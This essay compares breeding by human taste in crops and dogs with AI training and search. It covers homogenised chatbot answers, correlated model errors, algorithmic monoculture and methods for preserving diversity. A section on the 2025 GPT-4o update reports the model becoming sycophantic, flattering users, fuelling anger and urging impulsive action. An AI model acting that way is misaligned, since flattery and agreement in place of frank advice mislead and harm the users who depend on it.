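In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these numbers exaggerate the sameness. Jiang and colleagues' reference point was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score much higher because they share a topic and a format. For example, a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief express different ideas, but both are short sentences about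 time.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, 61% scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The answers do repeat each other, but considerably less than the original comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues' paper now describes the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

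Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 9,000 new metaphors from 15 models on 12 topics. Time was one of the least varied topics. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors about time, but the models could still produce alternatives, including sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles.

Nobody knows whether people would do better. Comparing time to a river is ancient, and most human writers might do it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

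Neither paper compares models before and after preference training, so neither can show that human taste caused the sameness. Jiang and colleagues say the cause is unclear and suggest companies may use similar data or train on each other's output. If so, a user who switches to another company's chatbot may find the same habits.

### Image generators

The evidence about human taste is more limited for image generators. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026) reviews research on adapting them to people's preferences and lists loss of diversity among the main ways this can fail. People also speak of "the Midjourney look", after the image service whose users pick their favourite images. A recognisable look is weak evidence of lost variety, though, because a painter can have one and still paint very different subjects.

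Yoon and colleagues ran a more direct test by retraining Stable Diffusion on its own pictures, but they simulated people's liking for fine detail instead of asking people to choose. The loss of variety is also hard to notice in normal use, because someone who requests one picture can see whether it looks good but would need to compare hundreds to see how alike they are.

### Independent tastes and shared signals

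Human taste steered both Picbreeder and the training of chatbots, with very different results. One explanation is that narrowing depends less on taste itself than on how many independent tastes guide the search and whether people respond to a shared signal, such as a count of earlier choices or a single reward model.

Suppose 100 people each choose their favourite of three kinds of picture, and 40 choose faces, 30 cars and 30 insects. If every choice becomes a parent, the next round contains all three kinds in those proportions, and the effective number of kinds is 2.9. Suppose a developer instead trains a generator on a reward model that scores each kind by its share of the votes, so that faces get 0.4 and the others 0.3. If the generator starts with equal shares and β is 0.02, training raises the share of faces to about 99%. The tastes are the same in both cases, but the reward model combines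 them into a single score before anything is selected, instead of letting each person select separately.

Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each item in a large set of open-ended answers and pairs of answers, and the raters often disagreed. Reward models predicted human ratings less well for the answers people disagreed about, even when overall quality was similar. A single score can't show that half the raters love an answer and half dislike it.

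The experiments support both parts of the explanation. Gautheron and colleagues changed only whether participants could see a shared signal, and diversity fell. The evidence on the number of tastes is weaker because it comes mainly from Earle and colleagues' personalities, which all ran on one model and whose apparent variety was partly noise.

A large group of people may also have only a few independent tastes, just as a large herd can have a small effective population size. If any two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 raters' scores is only about as stable as the average of ten independent raters' scores. Typicality bias is one reason to expect such a correlation.

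Picbreeder is a partial exception. Its home page promoted popular images, a shared signal much like the counts in Gautheron and colleagues' markets, yet its archive became very varied. A shared signal probably does less damage if people can easily ignore it, as they could on Picbreeder, and if the search keeps the options they pass over.

Disagreement is also less likely to preserve variety if everyone filters the same outputs, as in Falahati and colleagues' model. On Picbreeder, by contrast, someone who hated insects could breed images of faces without removing any insect images.

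The explanation leaves out causes that have little to do with taste, such as chat templates and chance during training. It also cannot show how much of the similarity between companies' chatbots comes from raters with similar habits and how much comes from similar training data. A more direct test would give the same number of choices to ten people in one search and to a thousand in another, and run each search with and without a popularity count. Gautheron and colleagues varied the count but not the size of the crowd. Earle and colleagues did vary the crowd's size, but their crowd was one model playing many roles.

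## Does a narrowed AI search become fragile?

Narrow gene pools harmed both potatoes and dogs. Ireland's potatoes failed together, while flat-faced dogs got breathing trouble along with the look people wanted. Many AI systems could likewise fail together, or pick up an unwanted trait along with one people like. A narrowed search could also leave few good starting points when people's tastes change. Researchers have measured all three problems, but few of their studies separate the effect of human taste from other causes.

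### Two firms and one algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term suggests a comparison with uniform crops, which a single disease can ruin. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and the three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A good ranking lists them in that order, and a bad one moves the best applicant to last place. Each firm has a recruiter who produces a good ranking 70% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter. Either firm can instead use an algorithm that produces a good ranking 90% of the time but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. The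 table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| The firm uses | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 7.00 | 7.85 |
| Its recruiter | 6.85 | 7.05 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does. Yet if both use it, they average 7.00, less than the 7.05 they would get from their recruiters. Both firms miss the best applicant only if every ranking in use is bad. That happens 10% of the time with the shared algorithm and 9% of the time with two independent recruiters.

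The loss here is under 1%, and Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4% in their own example. They also find that sharing an algorithm does no harm, or even helps, under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing selfishly still get at least half of the best possible total. Their proof assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. If the sources of advice can violate this assumption to any degree, the loss can be arbitrarily large. A shared blind spot may violate it, so the result is less reassuring about a disaster than about ordinary errors.

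In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured how often different systems fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each fail 10% of people, both would fail 1% by chance, so if both actually fail 3%, the score is 3.

In one experiment, researchers trained models for different tasks on either the same examples or separate ones from the same source, such as US census records. Models trained on the same examples were generally more likely to fail the same people than models trained on separate ones. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

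Sharing a large base model had mixed effects. Bommasani and colleagues expected it to make models fail together more often, but in a task with photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared base did so less than models trained from scratch. They suggest that the base model's much broader training data kept these models from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. Models with a common base therefore don't necessarily share a weakness, though the base can create one, as the shared cytoplasm did in maize. A security flaw in a widely used model, for example, may expose many of the products built on it.

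### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The random baseline is easy to exceed, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and both people and models choose those more often.

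In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of forecasts, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is rough because that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

More recent models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong in 8% of cases would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent, but in nearly 5% with that correlation.

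Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. For the three strong models this is 1.4. Ten smaller models and prompt variants, with a correlation of 0.21, are worth about 3.5.

Taking a vote among several models may therefore help less than it seems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

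Accuracy is one of the better predictors of shared errors. On Kim and colleagues' leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often. Being from the same company added only two points. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between pairs from the same company and from different ones. By contrast, a strong model and a weaker one had an error correlation of only 0.07.

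Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges on one test, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The mixed group did better on a second test, about safety. Diversity can reduce accuracy, just as a farmer may lose yield by growing a wider range of varieties.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) is the study most relevant to a narrowed search. Tieman and Markou collected answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and checked whether models with similar answers also failed together on ten separate tests. Similarity in meaning, the measure Jiang and colleagues used to show how alike chatbots are, barely predicted shared failure. The average score for shared failure, where 0 means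 no more than chance, was 0.141 for the models whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those whose answers were furthest apart.

Tieman and Markou's other measure used a file compressor, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. If two models' answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns of wording and order, whatever they mean. By this measure, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. The relationship is modest, and it doesn't show that making two models write differently would make them fail independently. Still, the result resembles the case of the potato, whose high nucleotide diversity didn't protect it from blight. The number of different ideas models express is a poor estimate of their shared weaknesses.

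Some findings are less worrying. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), one group of models had an average correlation of 0.90 in how far their answers deviated, but Claude and Gemini were nearly independent, at 0.12. Shared errors can also come from the test itself. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) traced the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, to a preference for certain answer letters, and most of that came from one small model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists similar training text, the way questions are constructed and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes of shared errors.

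Human taste is not on that list, and there is little evidence on whether it should be. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models just 100 steps of preference training, and the correlation of their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the direction of the change depended on which models they included. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on large models before and after full preference training. Models clearly make correlated errors, but it is not clear that training on human preferences is a major reason.

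### The update that flattered its users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and gives each a weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

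A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, and the users' signal scores the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the users' signal has 10% of the weight, the frank answer is ahead by 0.06. At 30%, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.02. Suppose also that the two answers start out equally likely and that β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.02. After training, the frank answer's share is about 95% in the first case and 27% in the second.

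The warning signs before the release were weak. The standard tests looked good, and most users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model.

OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, which suggests that users rewarded flattery itself and not something that came with it. In that case, flattery resembles the flat face that breeders chose in bulldogs, and the bad advice resembles the breathing trouble that came with it. Hitchhiking would mean that flattery spread only because it happened to occur in answers that were good for other reasons.

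OpenAI's account can't settle this, because a thumbs-up applies to a whole answer. The user may have liked the warm tone, the agreement or the useful information. Researchers could separate these by showing people the same advice with and without praise, as well as equally warm answers that disagree with them, but OpenAI reports no such test.

Lost variety probably played little part, because even a model with a wide range of answers would have become more flattering if its training rewarded flattery. The episode is good evidence that selection by taste can produce a harmful trait, but weak evidence that a narrow model is more fragile than a varied one.

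The update reached more people because ChatGPT had the same default personality for everyone. It had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default can't suit them all. Switching to another company's chatbot may not have helped much, since experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem across the industry.

### Searches without good starting points

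Just as a breed can lack the alleles for a new trait, a search can lack the finds that would have led to a new goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls such finds stepping stones and argues that they often look unpromising. Its example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person must first push their fingers further in.

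Lehman and Stanley tested the argument on simulated robots in a maze. One version of the search kept the robots that finished closest to the exit. Another, called novelty search, ignored the exit and kept the robots that finished somewhere no earlier robot had. A third kept robots at random. The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit, so robots had to pass through low-scoring areas to reach it.

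| Maze | Closest to the exit | Novelty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, aiming for the exit worked no better than choosing at random. But novelty search lost nearly all its advantage when robots could leave the maze, because they could then keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside. Variety helped only when the robots also learned something about the maze by behaving in new ways.

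Novelty search also didn't need an ever-growing archive. It still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs when Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest.

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) provides a more direct measurement. In it, AI agents invented new methods for training language models, and in each of 21 rounds the system kept three methods as parents for later ones. In 11 of those rounds, the best later descendant came from a parent other than the highest-scoring one. In one round, the parents scored 47.3, 45.2 and 44.2. The lowest-scoring parent led to a method that scored 52.5, while the highest-scoring parent's best descendant scored 48.4.

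The top scorer produced the best descendant in ten of the 21 rounds, compared with about seven expected if scores were unrelated to a parent's potential. Current quality is therefore some guide to future success, but a search that kept only the top scorer would have missed many of the best lines. This was a single family tree, examined afterwards, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other searches.

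Two other experiments support keeping varied finds. In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020), the variety and quality of robots' ancestors were a good predictor of the final robots' performance. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026), agents that could see a shared archive found better statistical models than agents that started afresh in each round. The second comparison is somewhat biased towards the archive, because the agents without one could keep only the best result of their final round.

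A much larger study, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), found no general benefit from searching more broadly. It used over 3.1 million model outputs to compare 30 ways of running a search on three mathematical problems. Choosing from a larger set of top solutions brought no significant gain over the baseline, which always built on the best solution so far. The best method returned to a random earlier solution 20% of the time, but its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for the number of methods tested. The full version of a popular program, with a diverse archive and several separate populations, ranked last.

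These results are consistent if stepping stones matter mainly when the direct route is misleading. Gupta and colleagues' problems also had a fixed goal, and none of these experiments tested what happens when people change their minds. A suitable experiment would let people breed images by taste, then give them a new aim and compare their progress with that of people who started from a more varied archive.

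A find can also look perfect and still be a poor starting point. Kumar and colleagues compared the internal structure of the original Picbreeder skull network with that of their trained copy. Information in the copy was scattered and tangled, so changing one feature tended to disturb others. The Picbreeder network was much better organised and easier to vary in sensible ways. The search that followed human taste produced the better starting point in this case, though it is a small example from a paper arguing for a hypothesis.

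### The conditions for a disaster

Crop uniformity led to famine when the plants shared a weakness, a threat that exploited it arrived, and people depended on the crop and had no reserve. The AI cases only partly meet these conditions.

| Harm | Shared weakness | Matching threat | Dependence | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models failing together | Common in tests | Misleading cases or deliberate attacks | Varies with the use | People, or models with different errors |
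| The 2025 ChatGPT update | One model for all users | Situations that called for disagreement | High for some who sought personal advice | The previous version |
| A search without starting points | Finds with few useful differences | A new aim | Usually low | Earlier finds, if anyone kept them |

The strongest objection to the comparison with crops is that a company can repair a shared model for everyone at once. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that the update was not working as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. American seed companies, by contrast, had to grow new seed before replacing their vulnerable maize. If each user had been given a slightly different model, OpenAI would have had many more versions to check and repair.

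Central control also let the fault reach users within two days. A company can repair only the weaknesses it knows about, and only on its own servers, so people who have downloaded a model must replace their copies themselves. Repair is also harder when the weakness comes from something many companies' models share, such as similar training data.

A search that keeps returning to the same few ideas usually means a missed gain, not a disaster. Unlike a crop failure, an image generator drawing another fox leaves no one hungry. The loss can still be large if the missing idea would have been a useful drug or a safer design, but people rarely notice the lack of something they never saw. Kleinberg and Raghavan make a similar point about shared algorithms, whose harm can persist at a low level without any shock to draw attention to it.

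A shared failure can also seriously harm one person without being a disaster for society. A job applicant who is wrongly rejected can try another employer, but that helps little if the other employer's model makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and firms with perfect judgement would all have rejected the same three quarters, so the 20% does not measure how many people were wrongly rejected.

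## Can lost variety be recovered?

Breeders can bring back a lost allele if it survives in frozen samples or another breed, and they can slow further losses by limiting how many offspring each parent has. AI developers can similarly return to stored models and results, add fresh samples to a search, or prevent a few favourites from producing all later candidates.

### Gene banks and stored models

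Gene banks around the world store almost 6 million samples of crop plants, according to Crop Trust's *New FAO Report Checks Up on the Health of Crop Diversity Conservation* (2025). The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Arctic Norway holds backup copies of many of them. Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reports that the vault holds more than 1.4 million samples from over 130 gene banks. These backups protect against the loss of a gene bank, but not against the loss of a variety that nobody collected.

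Frozen seed keeps its alleles but stops adapting. In 1967 a researcher collected 93 samples of maize from 66 farming families in the Mexican state of Morelos and put them in a gene bank. *Genetic diversity and selection signatures in maize landraces compared across 50 years* (McLean-Rodríguez, Costich and colleagues, 2021) reports that fifty years later only 12 of the families still grew landraces. The researchers compared 13 samples from those families' fields with the matching samples in the bank. Heterozygosity was the same, and the field maize had only 3.1% fewer variable DNA positions. But eight places in its genome showed signs of selection, possibly because farmers had kept choosing large ears and wide kernels. The stored seed lacked these changes, but the bank still had maize from the 54 families who had given up landraces.

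*Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* (Oldenbroek and Windig, 2022) cites a prediction that stored stock will become less competitive as living animals improve, unless breeders change their goals. In one study it reviews, old bulls added little when researchers ranked them by the current breeding goal, but more when the goal changed or diversity was given more weight.

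Holstein cattle show the value and the limits of a gene bank. All Holstein bulls in the United States descend through the male line from two bulls born in the late 1800s. In *Reconstitution and modernization of lost Holstein male lineages* (2020), Dechow, Liu and colleagues found semen from two other male lines in the American gene bank and used it to produce seven bulls and eight heifers from elite modern cows. DNA tests of the young bulls suggested that the old lines could reach the breed's average economic merit in one generation, though with worse udders and build. The USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Old Bulls Bring New Genetic Benefits To Light* (2023) reports that the daughters gave as much milk as other Holsteins of their age.

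Yet in 2026 The Bullvine's *Holstein's $40,500 Inbreeding Bill and the USDA Bulls* found no formal programme for these male lines at three major American cattle organisations. One reason may be that the benefit is uncertain, since only the Y chromosome, a small part of the genome, passes unbroken from father to son. Breeders also make little use of the gene bank as a whole. By 2023 it had released almost 11,000 samples in 24 years, about 1% of its collection.

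A stored AI model has similar limits. It can still do everything it could when the developer saved it, but it has no information about later events. Its owner may withdraw it, or users may ignore it because newer models are better at most tasks. An archive of results contains only what somebody chose to save. Picbreeder's archive, for example, left out the millions of images that users passed over.

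Recovery is still much easier with a file than with an animal. If only semen remains from an extinct cattle breed, the breeder has to start with cows of another breed. The first calves are half the old breed, and if the breeder keeps inseminating each generation of daughters with the stored semen, the fifth generation is about 97% the old breed. Each dose of semen can be used only once. Seed slowly dies in storage, so gene banks must regrow it periodically, and McLean-Rodríguez and colleagues note that this can cause genetic drift or inbreeding. A file can supply any number of exact copies. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT in about a day.

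However, restoring an old model also restores its faults and discards every improvement made since. A developer who wants both the old variety and the new abilities has to merge the two models or train one on the other's output, which is more like crossing two breeds than restoring one from frozen genetic material.

### The Dalmatian and the Pointer

Dalmatians show how a breed can regain an allele from outside. Their urine contains far more uric acid than that of other dogs, and it can form stones that block the urinary tract. *Mutations in the SLC2A9 Gene Cause Hyperuricosuria and Hyperuricemia in the Dog* (Bannasch, Safra and colleagues, 2008) traced this to a recessive allele. All 247 Dalmatians tested had two copies of it. None of the 378 dogs tested from 58 other breeds carried it, though four Bulldogs and Black Russian Terriers with current or past urinary stones did.

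The faulty allele lies close to a gene that affects the size of a Dalmatian's spots. It probably spread by hitchhiking when breeders selected dogs with more distinctive spots. If so, the whole breed lost the healthy allele because of breeders' taste in coat patterns, and breeders couldn't recover that allele by selecting among Dalmatians.

In 1973 the geneticist and Dalmatian breeder Robert Schaible crossed a Dalmatian with a Pointer. He then bred the descendants to Dalmatians for five generations, keeping dogs that had inherited the normal allele. According to *The Dalmatian/Pointer Backcross Project* (Powell, 2011), this took seven years.

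Each backcross halves the average share of Pointer DNA, from 50% in the first litter to about 1.6% after five generations. The normal allele would probably have disappeared too if Schaible had not selected for it. A dog with one copy passes it to half its puppies on average, so in a single line of descent it has a one in 32 chance of lasting five generations. A urine test could identify the puppies that inherited it. In later dogs from the project, the ratio of uric acid to creatinine, another waste product, was 0.23 to 0.47 with the normal allele and 1.2 to 4.0 without it.

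Getting the dogs accepted took much longer. The American Kennel Club registered Schaible's first dogs, but Dalmatian breeders objected, and in 1981 the club stopped registering their descendants. It resumed registering them in 2011, after the mutation's discovery had led to a DNA test and most Dalmatian club members had voted in favour. Farrell and colleagues confirm that the descendants meet the breed standard.

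Crossing is harder when a breed has lost variation throughout its genome. The Norwegian Lundehund, a small dog once used to hunt puffins, went through bottlenecks in the 1940s and 1960s. It has small litters and often suffers from a serious intestinal disease. In 2014 the Norwegian Kennel Club began crossing it with other Nordic breeds. *Genetic Rescue of the Highly Inbred Norwegian Lundehund* (Melis, Pertoldi and colleagues, 2022) found that average heterozygosity rose from 0.043 in Lundehunds to 0.272 in their first crosses with the Buhund. In the same study, Lundehunds had 247 long stretches of DNA in which both copies were identical, the first crosses had none, and the next generation, bred back to Lundehunds, had 116.

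The early results are encouraging. Litters from the backcrosses averaged 4.2 puppies, compared with 3 for Lundehunds, and no crossbred dog had shown signs of the intestinal disease, though the oldest backcrosses were only five years old. Crossing with Buhunds can also introduce bad hips and hereditary eye disease, which Lundehunds usually don't have, so vets check the crosses before they breed. Melis and colleagues cite simulations in which the benefits of one cross faded unless breeders repeated it.

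### Fresh samples in an AI search

Outcrossing in an AI search means adding material that people's earlier choices have not shaped, such as real data, outputs from an old model or new random candidates.

The example with ten kinds of image shows how this works. People favour one kind by 1.2 to 1, and the program draws a tenth of each round evenly from the original ten. If p is the favourite's share, its next share is

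p' = 0.9 × 1.2p / (1 + 0.2p) + 0.1 × 0.1

The share stops changing when p' equals p, which happens at about 51%.

The same rule can restore variety to a search that has only the favourite left. The table compares two searches that start from that point, one that adds 10% fresh images in every round and one that adds them only in the first.

| Rounds | Favourite's share, fresh images every round | Effective number of kinds | Favourite's share, fresh images once |
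|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 1.2 | 91% |
| 5 | 71% | 1.9 | 95% |
| 10 | 61% | 2.6 | 98% |
| 20 | 54% | 3.2 | 99.7% |
| Long run | 51% | 3.5 | 100% |

Adding the restored kinds only once has almost no effect after 20 rounds, because people keep choosing against them. One cross was enough for the Dalmatians because breeders deliberately selected the restored allele. So a developer who brings back a lost style of writing must either keep adding examples of it or change the reward so that it can survive.

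The calculation also holds only if someone can still draw from the original ten kinds. A developer who kept the early data can do this easily. New human material may be harder to find. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, tried to collect human metaphors and failed.

### Limiting each parent's contribution

Lewis and colleagues found signs of popular sires in every dog breed with enough data. Livestock breeders can control this problem with optimal contribution selection, which calculates how many matings each animal should have. *Impact of kinship matrices on genetic gain and inbreeding* gives the formula for dairy bulls. If c_i is bull i's share of the matings, a_i its predicted merit and R_ij its relationship to bull j, the breeder chooses the shares to

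maximise Σ c_i × a_i, while keeping Σ c_i × c_j × R_ij ≤ C

The first sum is the average merit of the chosen parents. The second is their average relatedness, and C is the highest level the breeder will accept.

Suppose bull A has a merit of 10, his full brother B has 9 and an unrelated bull C has 7. The relationship is 1 between a bull and himself, 0.5 between full brothers and 0 between unrelated bulls.

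| Matings for A, B and C | Average merit | Average relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 9.5 | 0.75 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 8.5 | 0.50 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 9.0 | 0.50 |

If the limit is 0.50, the last row is the best possible plan. It keeps relatedness as low as using only A and C in equal numbers does, but its average merit is half a point higher.

In early simulations, this method gave up to 60% more genetic gain than breeding from the best animals, at the same rate of inbreeding, according to *A fast Newton–Raphson based iterative algorithm for large scale optimal contribution selection*. The benefit was much smaller in three simulated programmes for laying hens, where the method cut the rate of inbreeding by 3% to 10% and changed genetic gain by between −1% and +2%, according to *Analysis of different genotyping and selection strategies in laying hen breeding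 programs*. The difference presumably depends on how wasteful the original programme was.

*Most of the long-term genetic gain from optimum-contribution selection can be realised* notes that few breeders used the method as of 2015, largely because they couldn't give each animal exactly the calculated number of matings. A pig breeder, for example, can't easily predict which sows will be ready to breed. AI search doesn't have this problem, because a program can start from any stored file as often as it likes. But it needs a substitute for R, since images have no natural measure of relatedness unless the program records their ancestry.

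### Keeping the best of each kind

Fitness sharing is an older method from evolutionary computation that penalises common candidates. The program divides each candidate's score by the number of similar candidates, including itself. An image that scores 12 but has five near-copies drops to 2, below an image that scores 5 and has no near-copies. A taste for novelty has the same effect when each kind's appeal is divided by its current share.

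MAP-Elites, the best-known quality-diversity algorithm, divides the possible results into a grid. If the results are robots, the grid might be based on weight and height. Each cell keeps the best robot found so far for that combination. The program picks a stored robot, alters it slightly, tests the new version and finds its cell. It stores the new robot there only if the cell is empty or the new robot performs better than the one already there.

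People can supply the scores instead. Gachadoat and Lagarde (2025), in *PARAMEXPLORER*, built a tool for artists whose programs draw pictures from a set of adjustable numbers. One of its search methods works as follows:

1. The program draws pictures from random settings until it has k of them, and each becomes the start of a separate group.
2. It picks one stored picture at random and changes its settings slightly. Each group has its own typical size of change.
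3. The artist scores the new picture. The program stores it with its score and makes future changes in that group a little smaller.
4. When the collection gets too large, the program sorts all the settings into k clusters of similar ones and keeps only the highest-scoring picture from each.
5. If a cluster contained very few pictures, the program makes larger changes there. It then returns to step 2.

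Just after step 4, each surviving picture has the same chance of becoming a parent, even if the artist scored one far higher than the rest. This limits popular parents much as a cap on matings does. If the pictures have become too alike, the artist can also tell the program to step backwards, which makes all the changes larger again. One weakness is that the program groups pictures by their settings, so two clusters may contain pictures that look almost the same.

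Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let people define the kinds themselves in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*. People saw three results at a time and said which of two was more like the third. A model learned a measure of difference from these answers, and a quality-diversity search used it to separate the niches. On robot tasks, the learned measure worked about as well as measures researchers had designed by hand. It also made an image generator's pictures more varied, and people in a user study preferred them.

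### Diversity in preference training

Training on a reward model usually produces a single model, but developers can train several and reward them for behaving differently from one another. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) tests this with simulated robots that learn from comparisons between pairs of movements. One agent is trained only to maximize the reward model's score. Two others earn a bonus for behaving in ways that a second network can tell apart, but only while their predicted reward is at least 90% of the first agent's.

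This variety is mainly meant to improve feedback, since people give unreliable answers when two movements look nearly the same. With a perfect simulated judge, the method did about as well as its strongest competitor. When the judge answered at random in close cases, a walking robot scored about 750 with the method and about 400 with that competitor.

The gain depended on the amount of feedback. In one maze, the method scored 146 to the competitor's 111 after 20 comparisons, but 19 to the competitor's 31 after eight. The results varied widely between runs, and no real people took part.

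Driss and colleagues also tested a population in which each agent had its own reward model but no bonus for being different. The reward models became very similar, and the agents did little better than a single agent. A developer therefore can't count several reward models as independent tastes if they all learn from the same judgements.

The method creates variety during training but doesn't store it. After each round of feedback, the other agents start again as copies of the first, which is a severe bottleneck. A user whose taste changed would have to wait for the agents to diverge again, unless someone had saved the earlier versions.

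### Searching inside and outside a chosen region

*Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla, 2025) describes a search method for people who know roughly what they want but may change their minds. It explores computer simulations that produce patterns such as spots and stripes. The user sets a condition, for example that between 60% and 70% of the picture be filled, and the program labels every stored pattern by whether it meets that condition.

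For each new pattern, the program chooses a random target and finds the closest stored pattern. Half the time, on average, it considers only patterns inside the region, and otherwise it considers all of them. It then alters that pattern's settings and runs the simulation again. When the user changes the condition, the program relabels its stored patterns and carries on. Patterns that were useless for the old aim may be good starting points for the new one.

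The table shows the results for a simulation of two reacting chemicals and for Lenia, in which each point on a grid changes in response to the points around it.

| Simulation | Search | Patterns inside the region | Seconds per pattern | Seconds per pattern inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Random settings | 0.7% | 0.16 | 22.8 |
| Chemicals | Everywhere | 5.6% | 0.39 | 6.9 |
| Chemicals | Half inside, half everywhere | 13.7% | 0.41 | 3.0 |
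| Lenia | Random settings | 8.3% | 0.77 | 9.2 |
| Lenia | Everywhere | 11.0% | 0.82 | 7.5 |
| Lenia | Half inside, half everywhere | 19.5% | 0.85 | 4.3 |

The mixed search found suitable patterns about twice as fast as the search that explored everywhere, with almost as much overall variety. When Morel and colleagues made the program build only on patterns inside the region, variety there stayed high but variety elsewhere fell. These results are good evidence that a search can follow a preference without giving up everything else. But the region was fixed in advance for these tests, so they don't show how well the system works for a real person whose aims shift. The system also suits preferences that a user can state as a simple condition, and many tastes are hard to state that way.

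### What diversity costs

Keeping variety usually means accepting some candidates that people like less. In the example with ten kinds, suppose the favourite has an appeal of 1.2 and each of the others has an appeal of 1.

| Rule | Favourite's long-run share | Effective number of kinds | Average appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices only | 100% | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 10% fresh images in every round | 51% | 3.5 | 1.10 |
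| Appeal divided by current share | 11.8% | 10.0 | 1.02 |

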